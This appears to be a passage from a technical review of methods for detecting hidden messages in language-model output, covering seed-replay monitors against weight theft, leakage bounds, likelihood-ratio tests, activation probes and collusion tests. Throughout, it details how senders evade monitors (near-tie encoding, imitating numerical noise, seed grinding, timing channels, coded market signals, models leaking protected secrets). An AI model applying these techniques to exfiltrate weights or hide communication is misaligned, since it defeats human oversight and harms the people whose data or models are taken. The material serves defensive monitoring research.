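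The score alone raised too many false alarms, because about 0.1% of correctly sampled Qwen3-30B-A3B tokens got the worst possible value. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also ranked each token by its original logit. They call a token with a good score "safe". They call a token with a bad score "suspicious" if it is among the model's most likely tokens, and "dangerous" otherwise. In their main results, the cut-off is rank 8, so they count a suspicious token as carrying at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

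For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that the check would limit a sender to less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, slowing an attacker more than 200-fold. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

That comparison assumes that an unmonitored sender can fill every token with message bits, about 16 per token, which even a simple perplexity filter would catch. A careful sender is already limited by the model's entropy, which was about 0.39 bits per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B in Karvonen and colleagues' tests. The 0.5% limit works out at roughly 0.08 bits per token, so checking the seed slows this sender about fivefold. (The two studies used different prompts, so this is only a rough estimate.)

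Checking against the seed could help more if the receiver is a customer who can choose the prompts. The customer could request pages of random digits, in which a sender that preserves the model's output distribution could hide up to 3.3 bits per digit. With the seed, the monitor could still predict nearly every digit.

For this level of protection, the paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻² (1%), but its introduction gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The smaller figure is probably the intended one, since the paper's plots show false alarms in percent. The difference matters because the rate is per token. If false alarms were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% would flag about 5% of ordinary 500-token answers, and a rate of 1% would flag over 99%.

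A more serious problem with applying the measured limit to an attacker is that Rinberg and colleagues calculated it from ordinary text, where suspicious tokens are rare. An attacker can write far more of them without raising an alarm if the monitor responds only to dangerous tokens. The monitor therefore also needs to limit how often suspicious tokens appear. Rinberg and colleagues leave that decision to whoever runs the system.

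### Checking the theorems

Rinberg and colleagues prove three limits on leakage. The most general one covers a sender and receiver who both know the seed. The monitor calculates the probability of a whole text given the seed, allowing for numerical noise, and flags the text if its surprisal is τ bits per token or more. At most 2^(nτ) texts of n tokens can pass, because each has a probability above 2^(−nτ) and the probabilities add up to at most 1. A text that passes can therefore convey at most nτ bits. With 500 tokens and τ = 0.1, the limit is 50 bits, and the chance of successfully sending a random 60-bit message is at most about 1 in 1,000.

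The same theorem gives an upper bound on the false alarm rate, but it is useless in practice. The bound is

Kⁿ × 2^(−nτ),

where K is the size of the vocabulary. For 500 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and τ = 0.1, this is about 2⁸²⁵⁵, and every probability is below 1 anyway. The bound falls below 1 only if τ is more than log₂ K, or 16.6 bits. At that threshold the sender could use the full capacity of every token. The monitor has to measure its false alarm rate on ordinary text instead.

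The other two limits apply when the receiver doesn't know the seed. They hold if a random fraction f of positions have k accepted tokens and the rest have only one. Rinberg and colleagues suggest f = 0.02 and k = 2 as realistic values. Both proofs also require the seed to have more bits than the text, so that the sender can't pass the seed on to the receiver.

One of these limits applies when the random numbers depend on the earlier tokens and the sender has time to try only a limited number of continuations. It allows at most

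(f + δ) log₂ k

bits per token, where δ is a small margin. With the suggested values, this is just above 0.02 bits.

The other limit puts stricter conditions on the sender, who must commit to each token before a trusted system supplies the next random number. The formula is

log₂ k − h(1 − f) − (1 − f) log₂(k − 1),

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). With the same values, it gives 1 − 0.14 − 0 = 0.86 bits per token. Stricter conditions should reduce what the sender can hide, yet this limit is about 43 times as high.

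The formula appears to describe the wrong situation, giving the capacity of a channel that changes the sender's symbol 98% of the time. With only two symbols, the receiver can reverse every bit and be right 98% of the time, which is why the capacity is so high. But the proof describes a seed that chooses the token at random at 98% of positions. With two equally likely tokens, half of these choices would match the sender's intended token by chance, so the error rate would be 49%. The same formula then gives about 0.0003 bits per token.

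Even the 0.02 figure depends on f, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might increase f by finding prompts with more undetermined positions. A mismatch rate of 2% can also understate f, because numerical noise reverses only some near-ties, but the monitor has to accept both tokens at all of them.

### Hiding within the noise

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested two kinds of sender against four models in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. In ordinary text, between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens failed to match the seed, and between 41% and 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch. They generated text for one request at a time, so their figures exclude the noise from changing batch sizes on a busy server.

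The first sender didn't know the seed. It chose among the likeliest tokens when their logits were within 0.5 of the highest, and otherwise wrote the likeliest one. This gave it an estimated capacity of 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. The researchers turned Rinberg and colleagues' classification into a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. The rule never caught this sender, whose tokens were always highly ranked, but it raised an alarm in every series of 250 ordinary answers. Normal sampling occasionally picks a low-ranked token, and numerical noise can then make it look dangerous. (This sender's text is unusually predictable, so a two-sided perplexity test would probably catch it.)

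Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose combining weak evidence from many answers. Their monitor first measures how often ordinary answers contain a mismatch where the winning token led by more than a certain margin. A mismatch with a wide margin is harder to blame on noise. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − r).

A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, r is a cautious upper estimate of the rate of these mismatches in ordinary traffic, and λ controls the size of the bet. If r is 10%, for example, λ can be at most 5. At λ = 5, an answer with a wide mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and one without multiplies it by 0.5. The average factor on ordinary traffic is then 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow.

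The monitor does this for seven different margins and raises an alarm if the average of the results reaches 200. As with the running likelihood ratio described earlier, it can check after every answer and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 1%, including the risk that the calibration underestimated the ordinary rates. This guarantee applies only if the prompts, model, hardware and software stay the same as during calibration.

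The method caught the first sender every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and never flagged ordinary text. The second sender was harder to catch because it knew the seed. It wrote the prescribed token except where the runner-up was almost tied with it, and sent one bit at each of those positions. The table shows the results at the highest of the three message rates tested. The researchers created 1,000 series of 250 answers for each model by resampling.

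| Model | Ordinary tokens that don't match | Hidden bits per token | Series flagged within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models are mixtures of experts, and their ordinary text has more mismatches with wide margins. This makes hidden messages harder to detect, though four models are too few to show that the architecture causes the extra mismatches.

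At 0.030 bits per token, stealing a 100-gigabyte model would take about 26 trillion tokens. A 256-bit password or encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. Checking the seed therefore protects model weights much better than it protects small secrets.

A more careful sender could imitate the numerical noise. If an honest server would write the runner-up 30% of the time at a certain near-tie, the sender could also write it 30% of the time, using message bits to choose when. The proof that exact encoding leaves no signal would then apply again, with the distribution of texts for a given seed in place of p. This sender could hide no more bits than the entropy of the noise. If 2% of tokens switched to a runner-up at unpredictable positions, the entropy would be 0.14 bits per token. In practice it is lower because most mismatches occur at near-ties, so their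 positions are partly predictable.

### What has to be trustworthy

The check fails if the sender can choose the seed. Mächtle and colleagues point out that a sender can put secret bits into the seed and then run the sampler normally. The text matches the logged seed, so the monitor finds no mismatch. The researchers recovered 32-bit seeds from 300 tokens in about 34 seconds on one GPU, with up to 100% accuracy depending on the model and the type of text. That is 0.11 bits per token, more than the roughly 0.08 that Rinberg and colleagues' check would allow.

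A sender who can't choose the seed directly might keep restarting until a useful one comes up. Choosing among 1,024 attempts would hide 10 bits. Rinberg and colleagues therefore recommend that a trusted system generate each seed, tie it to a specific request, and limit and record retries. They also recommend not letting customers choose seeds. A customer's choice can help a receiver work out which tokens the monitor will accept, although it doesn't leak any secrets by itself.

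The log must match the text that was actually sent, and nobody should be able to change it later. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing cryptographic hashes of the records in several systems, so an attacker would have to break into all of them to alter an entry unnoticed. Speculative decoding makes the text harder to check because, to replay it, the monitor needs to know whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra token from the large model. A compromised server that supplies this information may be able to falsify it so that more tokens seem acceptable.

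The sender must not be able to predict which answers the monitor will check. If 1% of answers carry messages, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A subtle scheme may not be detectable from one answer, however, and a 99% chance of including at least 100 requires a sample of about 12,460.

The verification server must also be trustworthy. The company can keep the server's code simple and have separate teams run several independent copies. The server also holds the model's weights, so an attacker could try to steal them from it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest restricting the server's output to little more than its verdicts.

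Even with these precautions, the check detects only departures from the text the model should produce with the recorded seed, so it can't detect messages that the model itself has learned to write. It also doesn't cover information outside the text. If a compromised server could delay each token by either 10 or 20 milliseconds, the delays could carry one bit per token, about 12 times the limit that Rinberg and colleagues calculated for the text. They recommend sending replies at a steady pace, padding or cutting them to standard lengths, and blocking any outgoing message that doesn't answer an incoming request.

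## Hidden messages produced by the model's own probabilities

In the cases so far, something outside the model picked the tokens, such as an attacker's program that replaced random numbers with message bits. But the model's own probabilities can also carry a message. An attacker could train an email assistant to open with "Hello" more often when the user's files mention a lawsuit, or hide an instruction to do so in the prompt. The server would then sample normally, but the greeting would give anyone who knows the code some evidence of whether the files mention a lawsuit.

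A text whose hidden message comes from the model's own probabilities is an ordinary sample from the reference distribution p. The monitor computes p from the same weights and prompt, so p already includes the model's preference for "Hello", and no test against p can do better than guessing. Checking the recorded seed doesn't help either, because the seed, weights and prompt together determine exactly the text that the server wrote.

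The weights still let the monitor find out what the model would have done with different private information.

### Changing the private fact

Suppose the assistant chooses between two greetings with these probabilities:

| User's files | "Hello" | "Hi" |
|---|---|---|
| Mention a lawsuit | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Don't mention one | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The files mention a lawsuit and the assistant writes "Hello". With the real files in the prompt, "Hello" has a probability of 0.9, or a surprisal of only 0.15 bits, so it doesn't look suspicious. The monitor then replaces the lawsuit with something harmless and scores the same text again. The probability of "Hello" is now 0.1, and the log ratio is log₂(0.9/0.1), or 3.17 bits. A reader who knew the code and had thought there was a 50% chance of a lawsuit would be 90% sure of it after seeing "Hello".

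One time in ten the assistant writes "Hi" despite the lawsuit, and the log ratio is −3.17 bits. The average is 0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17 = 2.54 bits, which is the KL divergence between the two rows of the table. For a longer text the monitor adds up the log ratios of the tokens x_i:

L = Σ_i log₂ [ p(x_i | real input, text so far) / p(x_i | alternative input, text so far) ]

If the assistant makes five independent choices like this one, a reader who goes with the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time.

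The calculation takes two forward passes, and the monitor doesn't have to know the code. It works even if the model scrambles the fact with a key, as long as the key is in the weights or the prompt, because the monitor changes the fact and keeps the key the same. The earlier likelihood ratios tested where a text came from, while this one measures how strongly the text indicates the real input, which the monitor already knows.

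A private fact often has more than two possible values. The monitor can then compare the text's probability under the real value with its average probability over all the values, weighted by how common they are. If half of all users have a lawsuit, "Hello" scores log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits and "Hi" scores −2.32. The average score is 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information between the fact and the greeting, or the average amount that one reveals about the other. A yes-or-no fact can carry at most 1 bit.

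*Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) defines a similar measure called context influence and relates it to mutual information. One limitation is that the measure ignores the model's entropy, so a more confident model gets a lower score.

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of comparison to limit what an answer reveals while a system is writing it. A small model on the user's device reads a private document, and a larger model in the cloud sees only what the user has agreed to share. The device combines their probabilities to choose each token. For each token, it measures how far the document moved the distribution from a public reference based on the cloud's reply, and adds the result to a running total. Once the total reaches a fixed limit, the document no longer affects the answer.

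With a budget of 4 nats, the cloud's chance of guessing a random six-digit code is at most 34%, even in the worst case. In tests with a planted code, budgets of 4 and 16 nats kept the code out of all the answers. But some answers need the private document. When the cloud couldn't see the numbers in a set of maths problems, worked solutions averaged charges of 52 to 72 nats, and with budgets of 16 nats or less the system was hardly more accurate than the cloud alone. As Yuan and colleagues point out, the charge limits how much an answer depends on the document, but it doesn't measure how many bits a particular answer conveys.

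### Innocent text also depends on private information

The monitor has to see the private input to make this comparison. A company that logs prompts on its own servers can see it. An outside monitor that reads the messages leaving someone's laptop usually can't, and giving it the files would itself disclose them. The monitor also has to guess which fact to change. If the assistant's greeting depends on a medical diagnosis and the monitor changes only the lawsuit, the log ratio will be close to zero.

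A high ratio doesn't prove that anyone hid a message. For example, if a user asks the assistant to move a meeting that clashes with a court date, the reply may well depend on the lawsuit.

A secret can affect a model's answers even when the model has been told not to reveal it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused when asked directly for the number. The researchers then trained decoders on each model's replies to harmless requests. With the most revealing prompts, the decoders recovered every two-digit secret in the test set from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6.

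One likely reason is that the models avoid the digits they are supposed to protect, so a digit's absence gives it away. On Claude Opus 4.6, a long confidentiality policy made matters much worse than a one-line instruction, raising the share of digits recovered from 5% to 64%. (Guessing would get 10%.)

Fairoze and colleagues' best possible attack picks the secret that makes the replies most probable, which is the same comparison as the log ratio above. They had to estimate those probabilities from samples because the companies' services gave them only text, but a monitor with the weights could calculate them. Their work does not establish whether the models intended to leak the secrets, and nobody had trained the models to do so.

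A monitor with a trusted model that does the same job can measure how much dependence is normal. Suppose removing the lawsuit changes the log-probability of an email by half a bit under the trusted model and by 20 bits under the suspect one. The suspect model is then using the lawsuit in a way that the task doesn't seem to require. This is a reason to investigate, though the difference between the models might be innocent.

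### What the messages alone leave open

Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, study a monitor that reads every message but can't see the private record behind it. They give the monitor the frequency of each record, an honest sender's behavior, and the exact distribution of messages. They prove that the same message distribution is compatible with a range of leakage levels.

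In the greeting example, if half of all users have a lawsuit, the assistant writes "Hello" half the time, and its greeting reveals 0.53 bits about whether the user has one. An honest assistant that picked "Hello" or "Hi" at random would also write "Hello" half the time, but its greeting would reveal nothing about the lawsuit. An assistant that wrote "Hello" to every user with a lawsuit and "Hi" to everyone else would reveal 1 bit. The monitor sees the same mixture of greetings in all three cases.

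In general, the leakage can take any value from zero to the largest mutual information of any joint distribution with the right proportions of records and messages. Pairing records and messages at random gives zero, and the most informative pairing gives the maximum. Blending the two pairings preserves the proportions and changes the mutual information continuously, so every value in between is possible. The range is a single value only if there is just one possible record or one possible message.

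Telling the monitor what each message was for doesn't necessarily help. In one of Pandey and colleagues' examples, a sender reads an incident report and passes on one of 16 routes, along with one extra bit. An honest sender picks the extra bit at random, while a leaking sender copies it from a private field. Both always choose the right route, and for each route the extra bit is 0 half the time, so knowing the route doesn't help the monitor tell them apart. An auditor who could also see the private field would tell them apart with 75% accuracy from one message. After ten messages the auditor would be nearly certain, because an honest sender's bits would all match the field only 1 time in 1,024.

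These examples assume a new record for each message. If every email comes from the same user with a lawsuit, about 90% will start with "Hello", and a monitor that checks for an even mixture will detect the imbalance.

Pandey and colleagues also tested real monitors. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote messages that routed made-up incidents. One leaking sender chose among the model's ordinary responses so that each message revealed one private bit. This worked in all 8,192 test messages, and 98.6% of incidents still went to the right place, compared with 98.9% for the honest sender. A second leaking sender, designed to preserve the message distribution, revealed the correct bit 97.7% of the time. The table shows how well each monitor distinguished the leaking senders from the honest one.

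| Monitor | AUC, first leaking sender | AUC, distribution-preserving sender |
|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Short strings of characters | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Surprisal | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| Likelihood ratio that uses the first sender's rule, 1 message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Likelihood ratio that uses the first sender's rule, 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| Knows the code and the true private bit, 16 messages | 1.000 | 1.000 |

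The general monitors did no better than guessing. The likelihood ratio got an AUC of 0.645 on single messages, close to the 0.671 that Pandey and colleagues estimate as the maximum for any single-message monitor. It did much better on groups of 16 messages, flagging 56% of the first sender's groups and 1.6% of the honest ones at a threshold set in advance, though there were only 64 groups of each kind. To calculate the ratio, the researchers scored each text under all 64 possible private records using the original tokens, whereas a monitor in practice might have only the finished text.

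The ratio worked only because the honest messages revealed some private information. The model had instructions not to mention the administrative fields, but 19% of its messages mentioned at least one, and on average a message revealed an estimated 0.26 bits about the private bit. Pandey and colleagues prove that, in a balanced case, this kind of sender changes the message distribution in proportion to how much honest messages already depend on the private fact. If the honest messages revealed less, the monitor would therefore have less to detect.

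In this experiment, a program outside the model chose which messages to send, so checking the seeds might have exposed the leak. The theorem also covers leaks created by the model's own weights.

Pandey and colleagues suggest restricting what a sender can say. They replaced each message with a standard form that contained only the route, or a rejection if the message was invalid. The receiver made the same decisions as before, but the decoder's accuracy on the private bit fell from 100% to 50%. For a balanced private bit like this one, the remaining leakage in bits is at most twice the routing error rate, or about 0.03 bits here, even if the sender and receiver share a key. Standard forms wouldn't work for an email assistant, because its readers need the full text.

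### Models fine-tuned to leak

An attacker can also create the leak by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) study models fine-tuned to take a four-letter secret from the prompt and hide it in 32 tokens of normal-looking text. The monitor has the fine-tuned weights and perhaps also the base model from before fine-tuning.

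A difference between the two models' probabilities does not by itself show a leak, because innocent fine-tuning changes them too. A model trained to summarise legal documents will differ from its base model whether or not it also leaks secrets. In Westphal and colleagues' tests, perplexity and KL divergence rose but stayed within the range they consider typical of heavy fine-tuning.

They also calculate how small the change could be. Suppose the base model's two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and encoding the message requires the second. Raising the second token's probability just enough to match the first's takes a divergence of about 0.038 bits. They then apply this figure to a code that divides the vocabulary into 1,024 groups and carries 10 bits per token.

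That seems too optimistic for the attacker. With 1,024 groups, the message will almost always require a group that contains neither of the two likely tokens. If the other groups share the remaining probability of 0.2 equally, the same formula gives about 1.8 bits per token, which would be easy to detect. The small figure is more realistic for codes with two groups, like those in the experiments. Even then, the monitor would have to separate the leak from everything else that the fine-tuning changed.

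Changing the private fact avoids this problem because it compares the fine-tuned model with itself. Suppose each of the 32 tokens carries one bit, and the model picks from the correct group 90% of the time. Replacing the secret with another random one would change about 16 of the bits. By the same arithmetic as for the greetings, the log ratio would average about 41 bits.

Westphal and colleagues looked for signs of the secret in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. They recorded these while each model wrote 1,000 texts with different secrets, then trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict the secret from the activations. One kind of probe predicted the hidden bits and required knowledge of the code. At the final layer, it was right 95% to 100% of the time for most of the fine-tuned models, compared with about 60% for the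 base models. The other kind predicted a numerical representation of the secret and didn't require the code. It also did better on the fine-tuned models, but by a smaller margin.

The final layer's activations determine the next token's probabilities, so a probe there may partly detect the same preference as the log ratio. To see whether the activations contain anything more, Westphal and colleagues scrambled the bits so that nobody could decode the secret from the text. The bit probes then detected only three of the eight fine-tuned models. The other probes did better. They score the match between the predicted and true secrets, with 1 being perfect:

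| Code with scrambled bits | Llama-8B, base | Llama-8B, fully fine-tuned | Ministral-8B, base | Ministral-8B, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard letter codes | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Letter codes based on the model's own representations | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The fully fine-tuned Ministral models scored slightly below their base model, so the monitor would not have flagged them. Versions of both models fine-tuned with a lighter method all scored above the base models. The monitor needs a base model for comparison because the secret is in the prompt, which leaves some trace of it even in the base models' activations. It also needs prompts with known secrets to train the probes. Westphal and colleagues warn that attackers might learn to train models that avoid this kind of detection.

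### How much the receiver gains

All these methods look for a hidden message in the text or in the model that wrote it. Two recent proposals instead look at what the receiver does with the message, so they don't need a reference distribution of innocent text.

Anwar and colleagues compare the suspected receiver with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both do the same task with and without the message, and the auditor measures how much the message helps each of them. The difference is the steganographic gap:

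gap = (receiver's score with message − without) − (sentinel's score with message − without)

The normalised gap is the gap divided by the receiver's improvement. It is 0 if the message helps both equally and 1 if it helps only the receiver.

Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a coin through a series of flips while reasoning in codewords. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another also used "East" and "West". The second model's written reasoning improved its accuracy by 0.52. The same reasoning improved the accuracy of a sentinel that could decode only "Sun" and "Moon" by 0.37, so the normalised gap was 1 − 0.37/0.52 = 0.29. With a sentinel that could decode none of the codewords, the gap was 0.92.

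The measure can also show that a code isn't secret. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications from a biased dataset, in which nationality determined who got a loan. The model learned to signal the decision through the summary's tone, but the untrained sentinel could read the tone too. With the summaries, the sentinel and the receiver each predicted about 88% of decisions correctly. The sentinel improved twice as much as the receiver, so the normalised gap was −1.

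The result depends on which task the auditor chooses. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the letters in a model's written reasoning but left the digits alone. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to answer a maths question, because the sentinel could still read the numbers. It rose sharply when the task was to spot remarks about being tested. An auditor who used only the maths task would have missed those remarks.

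A sentinel that is less capable than the receiver can create a gap even if nobody has hidden anything. Comparing several sentinels helps, and so does giving them more time to reason, which let some of them work out the codewords. A receiver that recognises the test could do badly on purpose to hide its advantage. The auditor also has to be able to replay the message safely and see its effect straight away, so the method would miss a receiver that waits a month before acting.

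### Who reacts to the wording

Denamganaï measures whether the receiver uses a code in its normal work. In the market experiment described earlier, where the first letter of a seller's remark carried the code, Denamganaï compares how strongly the partner and an outsider react when the remark is reworded. The outsider is a copy of the partner's model without its private instructions and notes.

For each version of the remark, the test collects five replies and sorts them into four actions: lower the price, hold it, raise it or withdraw the offer. It then calculates the total variation distance between the two sets of actions. If the partner always holds the price after the original and always lowers it after the rewording, the distance is 1. Replies also vary by chance, so the test subtracts the distance between two sets of replies to the unchanged remark. The final score is the partner's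 average distance minus the outsider's.

The table gives the scores for 40 replayed turns in each condition. The last column shows how many of the ten markets a separate monitor flagged after reading every seller's messages.

| Condition | Partner minus outsider | Markets flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 |
| Shared reward, no code | −0.01 | 10 |
| Shared reward, plans stated openly | −0.10 | 10 |
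| Code | 0.59 | 6 |
| Code, with a stated plan that agrees | 0.48 | 9 (both rows are from the same markets) |
| Code, with a stated plan that disagrees | 0.53 | 9 |

The behavioural test gave clearly positive scores only when there was a code. The monitor flagged almost every honest market because the other sellers openly discussed minimum prices. It flagged fewer markets when there was a code and no stated plan.

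This test uses the receiver's own decisions, so the auditor doesn't have to invent a task, as they would for the steganographic gap. But it detects only codes that rewording destroys. If the seller had signalled "hold" by mentioning the weather and "lower" by mentioning transport costs, a faithful rewording would have kept the signal. Denamganaï tested one model in one market, with a scripted seller and a code that the partner had been told to follow. Agents that expected the test could also authenticate their messages and ignore altered ones.

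If training has put the code in the weights of the partner's model, the outsider, which is a copy of that model, will also react to the wording, and the difference between the two will shrink. Denamganaï proposes also testing an outsider model from a different company. Anwar and colleagues found possible evidence of a similar effect when they trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because models from the same family can partly read each other's ciphers.
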